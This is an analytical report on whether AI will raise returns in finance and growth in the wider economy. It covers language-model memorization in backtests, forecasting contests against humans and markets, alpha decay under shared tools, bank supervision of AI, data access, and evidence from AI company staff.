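The first of two good replies is that the 0.4% measures only the predictability the networks found, which may be less than what exists. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical lower bound on that shortfall and concludes that returns are more predictable than most researchers think. If so, the signal is hard to find partly because data is scarce, and anything that reduces the need for data would help.

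The other reply is that language models may do just that. Israel and colleagues point out that theory can substitute for data, because a model that starts with the right structure has fewer parameters to estimate. A language model starts with a good deal of accounting, economics and business history that it didn't have to learn from share prices. Given a report that a company's main customer has lost a lawsuit, it could infer the consequences even if the return data contain no similar case. The argument from scarce data is therefore weaker for language models than for the networks of 2020, but the argument from traders' reactions is as strong as before because other traders can use language models too.

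### Models that remember the answers

Researchers usually test a trading strategy by calculating how it would have performed in the past. This test can fail badly with language models, because their training data may include what happened. If a model trained on text up to 2023 "predicts" the crash of March 2020, the prediction might be based on the news of February 2020 or on later accounts of the crash.

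In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) measured how much GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had memorized. They asked it whether US economic growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5%, as it does in about half of all quarters, and told it to ignore all information from after 2010.

| Quarters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Up to 2010 | 97.6% |
| After 2010, which the model was told to ignore | 98.0% |
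| After the model's training data really ended (October 2023) | 40% |

The instruction made no difference, and the apparent skill disappeared once the answers could not have been in the model's training data. The 40% comes from only a few quarters, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o forecasts worse than chance, but a forecaster with a true accuracy of 98% would almost never score that low.

Hiding names and dates doesn't solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's conference call with investors after removing names, numbers, places and dates. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It recognised every such call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. They also prove that nobody can recover a model's true forecasting ability from its answers about a period it has already seen, since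 either skill or memory could have produced them.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a more general check. Its prompt contains only a company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, so any knowledge of what happened must come from training. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the measure of recall is clearly positive for dates before the training data ended, in December 2023, and falls to about zero over the following year. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) instead builds a portfolio solely from what a model remembers about past currency returns, which a strategy must beat to show skill.

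Forecasts made in real time avoid the problem. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked ChatGPT to forecast US inflation before the figures came out and found its forecasts largely inaccurate and stale. When they told it to pretend it was in the past, its forecasts were about as good as standard ones.

Memory also inflates results in trading. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites tests with a framework called FINSABER, in which much of the alpha credited to language models disappeared after researchers corrected for the models' memory of later events and for testing only on companies that had survived. These findings are a reason to disregard most claims about AI trading that rest on past data. They don't show that language models lack skill, because a model that has memorized the answers might also be able to work them out.

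### AI against human forecasters

Forecasting contests are a fairer test because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. On the website Metaculus, people and AI systems forecast elections, wars, economic data and other events.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 93% of the time. Professionals still took the top four individual places. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the team of ten, so the result applies only to the best systems.

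In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, an AI system came third in spring 2026. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer round, including first. De Neufville works with one of the companies that enter, but the leaderboard is public. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems finished first and second in September. Luck plays a large part in a contest of about fifty questions, so a win is weaker evidence than Wilson's comparison of teams. Both suggest that the best AI systems and the best human forecasters are roughly equal.

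The argument from noise allows for AI to match the best human forecasters. Noise limits people as well as machines, so AI could catch up with them and then have little room to improve. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes a similar prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because of "irreducible error". Alexander, who usually disagrees with them, has found no decisive answer to this prediction and expects the evidence to settle it within two years.

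A limit on how accurate forecasts can be doesn't protect the jobs of forecasters who are already near it, because an AI system that only matches them may still change their occupation. One of Alexander's test forecasts took an AI system five minutes and cost $8. A team of human forecasters would have needed weeks and charged thousands of dollars.

### AI against the market price

An investor has to beat the market price, which already reflects what many well-informed people know. This is harder than matching one good forecaster.

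ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The test gives forecasters the current market price, so anyone could get a decent score by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the results for 527 forecasters up to 11 August. Of those with enough settled questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it once he allowed for the number of forecasters tested. One AI system came close, as did the median of the human superforecasters.

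A month earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably matched superforecasters on the same benchmark. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *Not So Fast*. It argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the market is overreacting. If that is right, the AI cannot profit from the market's mistakes, however well it scores in a contest.

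Dominus's result is the best support here for the sceptics, but it doesn't prove that AI has no advantage over the market. A small advantage would be hard to detect among 527 forecasters, for the same reason that it takes 16 years to show that a trading strategy works. Also, many of the 527 were older or weaker models.

Some AI companies report large trading profits. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. FutureSearch reported beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rose or fell. An AI from Preseen, another forecasting company, came first in a Metaculus contest limited to financial questions, ahead of every human entrant. Alexander guessed in July that the best AI systems were very slightly better than the best people at finance and very slightly worse at everything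 else.

The contest result is the most reliable of these because Metaculus scored it. The companies reported the profits themselves, and founders whose AI lost money have less reason to talk about it. If FutureSearch's 25% came from one year, and the annual return on such a portfolio typically varies by 15 percentage points, its t-statistic would be about 1.7, which is promising but below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

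The Kalshi story also fits the argument about traders' reactions. When Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply its money by the same factor again, the founder said no, because it had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems had begun to compete for the rest.

### Small advantages can be worth a lot

Being right 52% of the time is of little use on a single bet, but the advantage adds up over many bets. An investor who makes 1,000 independent bets of equal size each year and wins 52% of them can expect 520 wins and 480 losses. That is a net gain of 40 bets, with a standard deviation of about 32. Her annual return-to-risk ratio is therefore about 1.3, and she would need about two and a half years, rather than 16, to reach a t-statistic of 2.

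Real bets are rarely independent, because share prices move together. If her 1,000 bets amount to only 100 independent ones, the ratio falls to 0.4 and the wait rises to 25 years. Trading costs reduce the gain further.

Gu, Kelly and Xiu still found valuable gains. Their best network explained 1.8% of the monthly variation in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investor who used its forecasts to decide how much of the index to hold would have raised her return-to-risk ratio from 0.51 to 0.77. Israel and colleagues caution that the study's figures leave out trading costs, and that the most predictable shares may be the most expensive to trade. They call the gains from machine learning real but "evolutionary, not revolutionary". But one extra percentage point of return is worth $100 million a year to a fund with $10 billion, enough to pay for a lot of computing.

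Large funds behave as if they agree. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that all three firms are using more AI in research and operations. Its *Citadel targets AI researchers in quant team expansion push* reports that Citadel has also begun looking for quantitative researchers inside AI laboratories.

### Most work in finance is not prediction

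Israel and colleagues limited their argument to predicting returns and named other tasks in finance to which it applies much less. The last row of this table extends their reasoning to office work.

| Task | Does the argument apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting monthly returns | Yes | Little signal, few observations, constant competition |
| Trading within milliseconds | Partly | Data are plentiful, but large orders move the price |
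| Forecasting how much prices will swing | Much less | Risk is far more predictable than return |
| Estimating the cost of a trade | Hardly | One database holds about 692 million completed trades |
| Reading filings, writing reports and code | No | Someone can check the result against a document or by running it |

A bank employs people to answer customers, check documents, write software and meet regulations, and few of them forecast share prices. Even analysts who recommend shares spend much of their time gathering and presenting information. CFA Institute's *AI in Finance* (2026) gives the example of collecting details of executives' pay from the filings of every company in a portfolio. AI can put these in a table, and each additional company adds little work. It makes some mistakes, but the analyst can check the table against the filings without waiting years to find out whether it was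 right.

AI can also pass the institute's exams, which lead to the best-known qualification for investment analysts. The institute argues that human judgement will remain essential, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it certifies human analysts. In its 2024 survey, 27% of respondents in analytical jobs used generative AI to prepare research reports and 16% used it to analyse companies and industries. These figures are too old to show how much analysts use AI today, but they show that analysts were using it for reading and writing before it could compete with the best forecasters.

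Even if a fund manager is right that AI won't improve her returns, it could still change finance significantly, because her firm might need half as many people to produce the same returns.

### Does the argument extend to the whole economy?

The argument about traders' reactions applies little outside financial markets. In most other industries, a useful discovery stays useful after competitors learn of it. If AI designs a cheaper battery and every manufacturer copies it, the inventor's profits may shrink, but buyers still get cheaper batteries. Even if AI were brilliant at predicting prices, national output would grow little as a result, because most of what one investor gains by predicting better than another is the other's loss.

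Feedback is slow in other fields too. A drug company may have to follow patients for years to learn whether a treatment prevents heart attacks, and a school can't quickly find out whether a new way of teaching reading helps children ten years later. AI can't test thousands of ideas a day in such work, as it can with code, so progress may be slower than programmers expect from their own experience. This matters for growth forecasts, because the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed thought that AI could add most to growth through research. Still, drug researchers can run large trials and repeat them, while market forecasters can't rerun the last century of share prices.

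The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will help most investors beat the market, and a modest reason to expect slow progress where results take years to arrive. It is a poor reason to expect little change in the economy as a whole, and its best-known supporters do not necessarily use it that way. Griffin called AI "garbage" in January 2026 but had become more positive about it by October, according to 赵's *对冲基金界乔丹”：AI“几乎肯定”目前处于泡沫之中*, a Chinese account of his interview with Bloomberg. By then every equity researcher at Citadel had an AI assistant, but he still thought that finding an advantage over other investors depended on human creativity. He also told Bloomberg that AI threatened white-collar jobs, that occupations such as translation would disappear, and that a golden age for entrepreneurs was coming.

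## The arguments from data access and competition: limits outside the model

Even an AI system that forecasts well may add little to a financial firm's profits. Sceptics in finance give two reasons that don't depend on how good the model is. First, AI lacks the data that matter most, such as client records and the terms of past deals. Second, firms profit by being ahead of their rivals, and no firm gets ahead by buying a model that its rivals also buy. The data argument is mainly about how soon AI will be useful, while the competition argument is about who will gain from it, not how much the economy will grow.

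### The data that AI lacks

Language models learn mostly from public text, and much of what a financial firm knows has never been public. A bank has years of records of its customers' payments and the terms of thousands of loans. A broker sees its clients' buy and sell orders before the rest of the market does. An experienced banker may know that the owner of a family company wants to retire within two years but would never sell to a certain competitor, and she has probably not written this down.

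Confidentiality, licences and old computer systems keep much of this information apart even inside a single firm. A team advising on a takeover must hide its plans from the bank's own traders. A licence for market data may let analysts read the data on a screen but not pass it to another company's AI. One customer's mortgage, credit card and savings may be in three systems that each spell her name differently, and an AI that sees only one of them can't tell how much she owes the bank in total.

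Banks took these obstacles seriously before AI agents became common. According to *Artificial Intelligence in UK Financial Services 2024*, a summary by the software company Daizy, firms in the British regulators' 2024 survey rated data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. They rated the safety and robustness of the models as the largest non-regulatory constraint, followed by a shortage of skilled staff. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a bank's old records improve only if someone works on them.

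Missing data can make AI look less capable than it is. If a loan officer asks a chatbot whether to lend to a particular bakery, the chatbot can only describe how bakeries usually do. With the bakery's account history, the same model could detect that revenue fell in four of the last six months. A loan officer who had only used the chatbot without that history might conclude that AI is bad at lending.

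### What bank supervisors require

A bank with well-organized data must still satisfy its supervisors, who worry about model risk, the danger of losing money through decisions based on a faulty or misused model. In the United States, the main guidance on model risk was issued in 2011 and remained in place until three federal agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how a bank should validate a model, generally before using it. Validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge" from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing in the bank to force changes.

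This takes time. In March, a bank's developers might finish a model that predicts which small businesses will default. If the validators test it on loans the developers never used, find it too harsh on restaurants and send it back, the bank might not start using it until September. If an outside company supplied the model, the validators may not be able to see its code or the data behind it, but under the guidance the bank should still validate it. Each time the supplier releases a new version, the validators have to repeat some of the work.

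However, the guidance hinders today's AI less than bankers' complaints might suggest. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast, so banks must decide for themselves how to control them.

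Supervisors have since begun to fill the gap. Tolomia (2026), citing Reuters, reports that by the summer the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, were asking about AI in every routine examination, mostly to find out what banks were doing. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a set of questions and risk levels that their examiners may use.

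On 4 November, following an executive order, the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining banks' use of generative AI and agents, which it calls "Super Intelligence". Its main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. By this standard, a simple program that can send payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal memos. The framework is guidance for examiners, and the OCC expects to revise it regularly. Guidance on outside suppliers is also unsettled, and in November the agencies extended the consultation on their proposal (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026).

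Explaining a language model's decision is harder than providing documentation. American law entitles a rejected loan applicant to specific reasons. A language model can always produce a plausible reason, but it may not be the one that determined the decision. In a report this spring, the OCC listed lack of explainability among the main challenges of advanced AI, but also said banks could consider using generative AI and agents more widely for "material financial decisions", according to a summary by the law firm Goodwin, *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026).

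Britain has no rules written specifically for AI in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) relies on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes named senior managers answerable for parts of the business. In January, a committee of MPs criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. A review commissioned by the FCA left both sets of rules unchanged, as A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) explains.

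The FCA published the guidance on 19 October in *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practices. Firms had welcomed the lack of new rules but found it hard to tell how the existing ones applied to AI, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap*, thinks the document does little to clarify what the regulator expects.

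Personal accountability could slow a firm down more than any technical rule. The regulators see no need for a senior manager in charge of AI, and Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, says the responsibility is likely to fall on the head of operations in many firms. If an AI system wrongly rejects a thousand borrowers, the head of operations may have to explain decisions that the lending team made with a model she didn't choose. She also gets little of the credit if the model succeeds, so she has good reason to ask for another three months of testing.

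Not all firms blame the regulators. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) covers three meetings with banks and insurers in late 2025 about what was holding back their use of AI. Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that the firms generally liked the current regulatory approach and saw no need for more detailed rules, but said that their own risk departments were cautious and might delay AI projects. Because the Bank supervises these firms, they may have softened their criticism of its rules.

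Some participants also said that AI agents were straining the usual controls (Jakubowski, 2026, *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales*). Agents can make more decisions than people can readily check. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes a person one minute to check, the bank needs about 21 people checking for eight hours a day. It can either check every decision and give up most of the savings, or check only a sample, which some supervisors may not accept for loans.

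The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law, but its strictest requirements don't yet apply. It treats AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for stand-alone systems of this kind. The amendments that postponed the rules were in force by late July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A European bank that avoids AI in lending today is therefore preparing for rules a year away or responding to other laws.

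Supervision seems to slow AI most where AI makes decisions about customers, and much less in ordinary office work. Even for important models, formal controls don't always stop a bank that wants to go ahead. Executives in FT Longitude's survey said an average of 20% of their banks' AI models ran outside the formal governance framework, according to EconoTimes.

### Bringing the model to the data

The best reply to the data argument is that AI can use a bank's records without having been trained on them. The bank can rent a model that runs inside the bank's own secure computing account, under a contract that forbids the supplier to train on the bank's data. When a loan officer asks a question, software searches the files she has permission to see and sends the relevant pages to the model along with the question. The takeover team's plans stay hidden from the traders because the search follows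 the bank's existing file permissions.

Financial firms were quickly adopting AI from other companies even before agents were common. Outside suppliers provided a third of the AI uses that British financial firms reported in 2024, up from 17% in 2022, according to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*. Not all of these uses involved confidential records.

The most sensitive uses will probably take longer. Most of the bank executives in FT Longitude's survey distrusted their data but still expected AI to make credit or risk decisions on its own within five years. They must think either that their data will be good enough by 2031 or that AI will cope with imperfect data.

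American supervision has changed faster than that. The agencies left generative AI out of their guidance in April, but less than seven months later the OCC's examiners had a framework for it. Banks still need controls, but they can now more easily predict what an examiner will ask.

Better AI also makes it cheaper to get access to data. Suppose moving a bank's old loan records into a searchable system would cost $20 million and save $3 million a year. It would take nearly seven years to pay for itself, and the bank might reasonably put it off. If AI agents wrote most of the conversion code and the cost fell to $6 million, the project would pay for itself in two years. Some costs would fall more slowly. An agent can find that a customer has three addresses on file, but someone may still have to call her to learn which is right.

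None of the surveys in this report measures how fast these costs are falling, and bringing a model to the data has limits that money doesn't easily remove. A bank can give AI access to its own records but not to its competitors', so thousands of AI systems each have data on one firm's customers, and no single system has data on the whole market. Unwritten knowledge is also hard to capture. If a bank recorded every conversation with its clients, the owner of the family company might stop mentioning his retirement.

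The data argument is therefore a good reason to expect AI to arrive late in some parts of finance, but a weak reason to think it will never arrive. Private data can also be a source of profit, because a firm with records nobody else can see can offer something that a rival with the same model can't.

### What a better model doesn't supply

A trading firm with the best forecasts still needs capital to buy shares, a connection fast enough to trade before the price moves, and often a licence. A wealthy family may stay with the same private bank for decades because it trusts one adviser. An insurer with a strong reputation can outsell a newcomer with a better model. If models improve for everyone, these other advantages could matter more.

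Trading by AI agents provides some evidence that factors outside the model also matter. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers two groups of agents that traded cryptocurrencies for their users, one with 3,505 accounts over 21 days and the other with 500 to 599 agents over the summer. Researchers gave several frontier models the same 416 situations from live trading and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions. The settings around the model mattered more than users' written instructions. For example, the risk level users chose on a slider strongly affected how much the agents borrowed.

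The agents were also bad at keeping gains. In 43% of positions, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within a day, but about half of these positions still ended in a loss. A mechanical rule that closed each position at a preset gain or loss would have earned 0.39% more per position. The result shows that access to a frontier model doesn't by itself produce a good trader. It is weak evidence about an analyst who spends a month studying a company, because these were short-term bets in some of the most erratic markets, where small differences between models are hard to detect.

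### The Grossman and Stiglitz paradox

One version of the competition argument applies even to a model that finds real bargains. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) builds on a paradox that the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described in 1980. If prices already reflected all available information, nobody would pay to gather it, but prices can't reflect information that nobody gathers.

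Suppose researching a company thoroughly costs $1 million. If its share price already reflected everything the research could reveal, any fund that did the research would lose $1 million, so funds would stop doing it. The price would then drift away from the company's true value, and research would become profitable again. In the long run, prices must be wrong by just enough for funds to recover the cost of their research.

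AI reduces the cost of research. If a model can do the same research for $1,000, many more investors will do it, and they will correct pricing errors that were once too small to bother with. Prices become more accurate, and the typical researcher's gain falls towards the lower cost. AI can therefore transform how investors work without making most of them richer.

### Ten funds with the same tool

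In this invented example, ten funds manage $1 billion each and earn the market return. A software company offers a tool for $2 million a year that finds mispriced shares. Trading these shares can earn $20 million a year in total, which the funds that buy the tool split equally.

| Funds with the tool | Gain per fund | Gain after paying for the tool | Excess return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $18 million | 1.8% |
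| 2 | $10 million | $8 million | 0.8% |
| 5 | $4 million | $2 million | 0.2% |
| 10 | $2 million | $0 | 0% |

The tool finds the same shares whether one fund has it or ten, but the excess return disappears when ten have it. The funds now pay the software company $20 million a year, which is all they make from the tool. They may have to keep paying, because that money comes from investors who sell shares for too little or pay too much for them, and a fund that cancelled its subscription could become one of those investors.

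The table's assumptions favor the funds. With ten of them trading the same shares, prices would probably correct sooner, leaving less than $20 million to divide. Each fund would then lose money on the tool, and some would cancel until the rest could cover their costs, as Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning implies.

### How fast an advantage disappears

Academic journals provided a test of this long before language models did. When researchers publish a strategy that would have beaten the market, they in effect give every investor the same tool. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff followed 97 such strategies from 80 studies, with data up to 2013. For most strategies, they tested buying the fifth of shares ranked highest and betting against the fifth ranked lowest.

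| Period | Average return per month |
|---|---|
| Covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

Returns were an estimated 26% lower after the original data ended and 58% lower after publication, compared with each strategy's own earlier record. (The simple averages in the table give declines of 31% and 55%.) Luck and selective reporting in the original studies can explain at most the 26% decline, because some traders probably heard about a strategy before it was published. At least 32 percentage points of the 58% decline therefore seem to come from investors who learned of the strategy and traded on it.

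Other details fit this explanation. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and the remaining returns were lowest for shares that were cheap and safe to trade. On average, though, about 42% of the returns remained. Trading costs and risk stopped investors from removing the whole advantage, and could do the same when many investors use the same AI model.

Meng and Chen use a formula to estimate how much AI might speed up the decay. They measure the half-life of a strategy, the time its excess return takes to fall by half:

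half-life = 0.693 ÷ (natural rate of decay + extra decay caused by AI)

The natural rate of decay is 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months. Under the assumptions that 70% of institutions use AI and that the correlation between their systems' signals is 0.6, the half-life falls to about 18 months. This implies extra decay of about 0.0265 a month, more than twice the natural rate. A strategy that earns an excess return of 4% a year at first would earn 1% after three years, compared with about 2.6% without AI.

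The 18-month figure follows from these assumptions and is not a measurement. The paper's tests use simulated fund returns, calibrated to real data on institutions' holdings. The formula is still useful because it shows what the answer depends on. For example, if the AI systems' signals had nothing in common, the extra term would be zero.

Real trading strategies offer a little more evidence. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) describes a strategy that uses language models to read news articles and trades on their content. Its return-to-risk ratio, measured over five years at a time, fell from peaks near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 in the years after 2018, when language models of this kind became widely available. The researchers who devised it attribute the fall to other investors using similar models.

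The same strategy's results are also evidence against the claim that a better model doesn't help. Its ratio was 1.5 with a model of 110 million parameters and 4.1 with one of 405 billion. But nobody had the larger model for most of the test period, so the test shows what an investor could have earned by being the only one with it. Recent models may also remember past events, which would inflate the results. If the effect is real, it suggests a better model is valuable to the first few investors who have it, like the tool in the first row of the ten-fund table.

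The data argument and the competition argument weaken each other. If firms keep their records private, each firm's AI will use different data, and the firm's advantage will last longer. If all firms can get the same data, their systems will converge and the advantage will fade, but then a lack of data can't be what limits AI. A sceptic can apply the data argument to a bank's customer records and the competition argument to public share prices, but can't apply both to the same business.

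### Private gain and output

A firm can get richer without producing more, which limits how far the competition argument applies. Trading gains are largely transfers, like the $20 million a year in the ten-fund example. GDP excludes trading gains on shares but counts the fees that funds charge.

A tool that does useful work is different, because it still saves resources when every firm has it. Suppose banks process a million mortgages a year at $8,000 each, and AI halves the cost. If only one bank has the tool, it can keep most of its saving, but if they all have it, they compete by cutting their fees until borrowers keep most of the $4 billion a year. The banks' profits may return to their earlier level, but the country can process the same mortgages with half the resources, and output rises if the staff and computers no longer needed are employed elsewhere.

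| What the AI does | Who has it | Lasting effect on firms' profits | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds mispriced shares | One fund | Large gain for that fund | Very small |
| Finds mispriced shares | Every fund | Little or none | Very small |
| Halves the cost of a mortgage | One bank | Large gain for that bank | Small |
| Halves the cost of a mortgage | Every bank | Little or none | Largest of the four |

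A banker who says that AI won't make her bank more profitable could therefore be right in both of the rows where every firm has the tool, even though AI has almost no effect on the economy in one row and its largest effect in the other. A forecaster who treated her statement as a prediction of low growth could be badly wrong. In the mortgage case, competition even increases AI's effect on the economy, because banks that don't adopt the tool lose customers to those that do.

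Better trading has some value to the economy because accurate share prices let promising companies raise money more cheaply than poor ones. But funds may spend far more on AI than this benefit is worth, since each also spends to take gains from the others. In Meng and Chen's model, private spending on AI exceeds what would be best for society, and the excess grows with the number of investors. They also find that heavy use of similar systems makes crashes more likely, so trading AI could reduce output at times.

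### Health care, law and manufacturing

The data argument applies to all three industries, while the competition argument is mostly about finance. Hospitals face obstacles similar to those in banks. Their records are confidential, often incomplete and spread across systems that don't share data, and an experienced nurse may notice that a patient looks wrong before any instrument detects a problem. Because these obstacles delay treatment that would make people healthier, they can hold back a real gain, not just a transfer from one party to another.

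Regulation differs by industry, and rules for banks' models don't apply to hospitals or factories. In the EU, high-risk AI built into products has until 2 August 2028 to comply with the AI Act. CADE Project's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*, written when the delay was still a proposal, lists medical devices, machinery and aviation systems among these products. But in factories, much of the missing information is about machines rather than people, so privacy is less of a barrier. An operator who can hear that a lathe is about to fail has knowledge that no document contains, but a year of audio recordings might capture much of it.

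Competition among hospitals or manufacturers doesn't cancel the benefits of AI the way competition among traders does. An earlier cancer diagnosis helps the patient just as much if every other hospital can make it too. Capital, licences and reputation will still affect which firms gain most.

Law is a mixed case. Statutes and published judgments are available to any model, but clients' documents are confidential, and so is most of what lawyers know about how past negotiations went. Much legal work, such as drafting a lease, is useful to both sides, and doing it faster saves resources. Litigation is more like trading. If two companies are fighting over $10 million, there is still only $10 million to win even if AI lets each side's lawyers file ten times as many arguments. The extra arguments may make the decision fairer, or may only add to the judge's work.

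## Do insiders know more, or expect too much?

AI company staff have better access to AI than almost anyone else, but they also have more reasons to believe in it, so their high forecasts could come from knowledge or from bias. Past forecasts provide some evidence that insiders know more. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, experts gave higher odds than superforecasters to the AI progress that followed, though both groups considered it improbable. Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs and output have been less accurate, and insiders have often expected large effects too soon.

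Four explanations for the gap depend on who is answering, not on how AI or the economy works.

| Explanation | What it predicts | How to tell it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Experience: staff use the newest models, mostly for programming, where AI is strongest | People expect more after using strong AI | Give similar workers different access at random, and ask for forecasts before and after |
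| Selection: people who expect transformation go to work on it | New recruits expect as much on their first day as they do later | Survey applicants before they join, including those the company rejects |
| Interest: staff hold shares, while others have jobs and standing to defend | Forecasts follow what people stand to gain or lose | Compare people who do the same work with and without shares |
| Habits of thought: engineers extend trends in capability, economists start from past growth, investors remember failed booms | People with the same tools and the same pay still disagree, according to their training | Ask the engineers and economists of one company the same question |

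These explanations can all apply to the same person. An engineer may join an AI company because she expects a lot from AI, find her expectations confirmed there, and own shares that gain value if she is right.

### What Anthropic's staff have seen

The best evidence that insiders know more from experience is the report by Wilmers and colleagues on work inside Anthropic, which draws on employment records, AI logs, staff surveys, calendars and 17 interviews. Commits (saved code changes) per engineer were 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. AI agents in the research department worked 19 hours for every hour an employee worked, about three times the company-wide ratio.

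These ratios depend on the researchers' decisions to include only sessions that employees started themselves, add up the hours of all the agents in a session, and assume that every employee worked 40 hours a week. If employees actually work 50 hours, the company-wide ratio falls from 6 to 4.8. Agent hours are also a poor measure of results. If an engineer has four agents work on the same problem for an hour and discards three of their answers, all four hours still count. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

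Wilmers and colleagues made a more informative comparison, between 192 engineers who adopted agents and 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They controlled for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters added much more code after they began using agents. The agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed than code the same engineers wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase.

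But the engineers chose when to adopt agents. Someone might start using them because of a large new project, and would have written more code that month anyway. The company also tripled in size within a year. It has not released the raw data, so outsiders can't check the result.

If AI lets an engineer write code five times as fast, and coding takes up 40% of her job, she becomes only about 1.5 times as productive overall. The other 60% of her work takes as long as before, so the whole job still takes 68% of the original time.

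A shortage of human attention also limits output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Even an infinitely fast agent would shorten a session by only a fifth if it asked just as many questions. The share of sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

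Anthropic also cites its revenue per employee, which is two to four times what Google's and Meta's were at the same age. This is weak evidence of productivity, because a company selling a scarce new product can earn a lot per employee no matter how its staff work.

### Is experience the same as knowledge?

Staff have watched AI become more useful year by year. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They estimated that the figures had been 28% and 20% a year earlier. Seeing their own gains more than double in a year gives them a reason to expect more, which someone who opens a chatbot once a week doesn't have.

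But her impression of those gains could be wrong. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in which experienced programmers worked on software projects they knew well, with AI allowed for some tasks and not for others. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. The experiment had only 16 programmers, and today's tools are far better, so it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up programming now. But it shows that people can use AI for months and still be wrong about whether it helps them.

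Anthropic acknowledges this problem, but finished code changes per engineer rose by 67% when its engineers adopted Claude Code, its programming agent, which roughly fits the 50% they reported. Its staff also said they avoided giving Claude the kinds of tasks that had slowed METR's programmers down.

Experience with AI varies widely between occupations. Anthropic compared the tasks language models could theoretically do in each occupation with the tasks people use Claude for at work. In computing and mathematics, the models could do 94% of tasks, but actual use covered only 33%, according to *Anthropic's Own Research Maps AI Job Displacement*. Fortune (2026) reports that the models could also do most tasks in business and finance, but that actual use in most fields was a fraction of what was possible. A banker may therefore have seen much less of what AI could do in her job than a programmer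 has.

Time spent with AI also differs. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, whereas the senior executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The executives' average includes people who don't use AI at all, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between users, but it suggests that many company leaders had little experience with AI when they made their forecasts.

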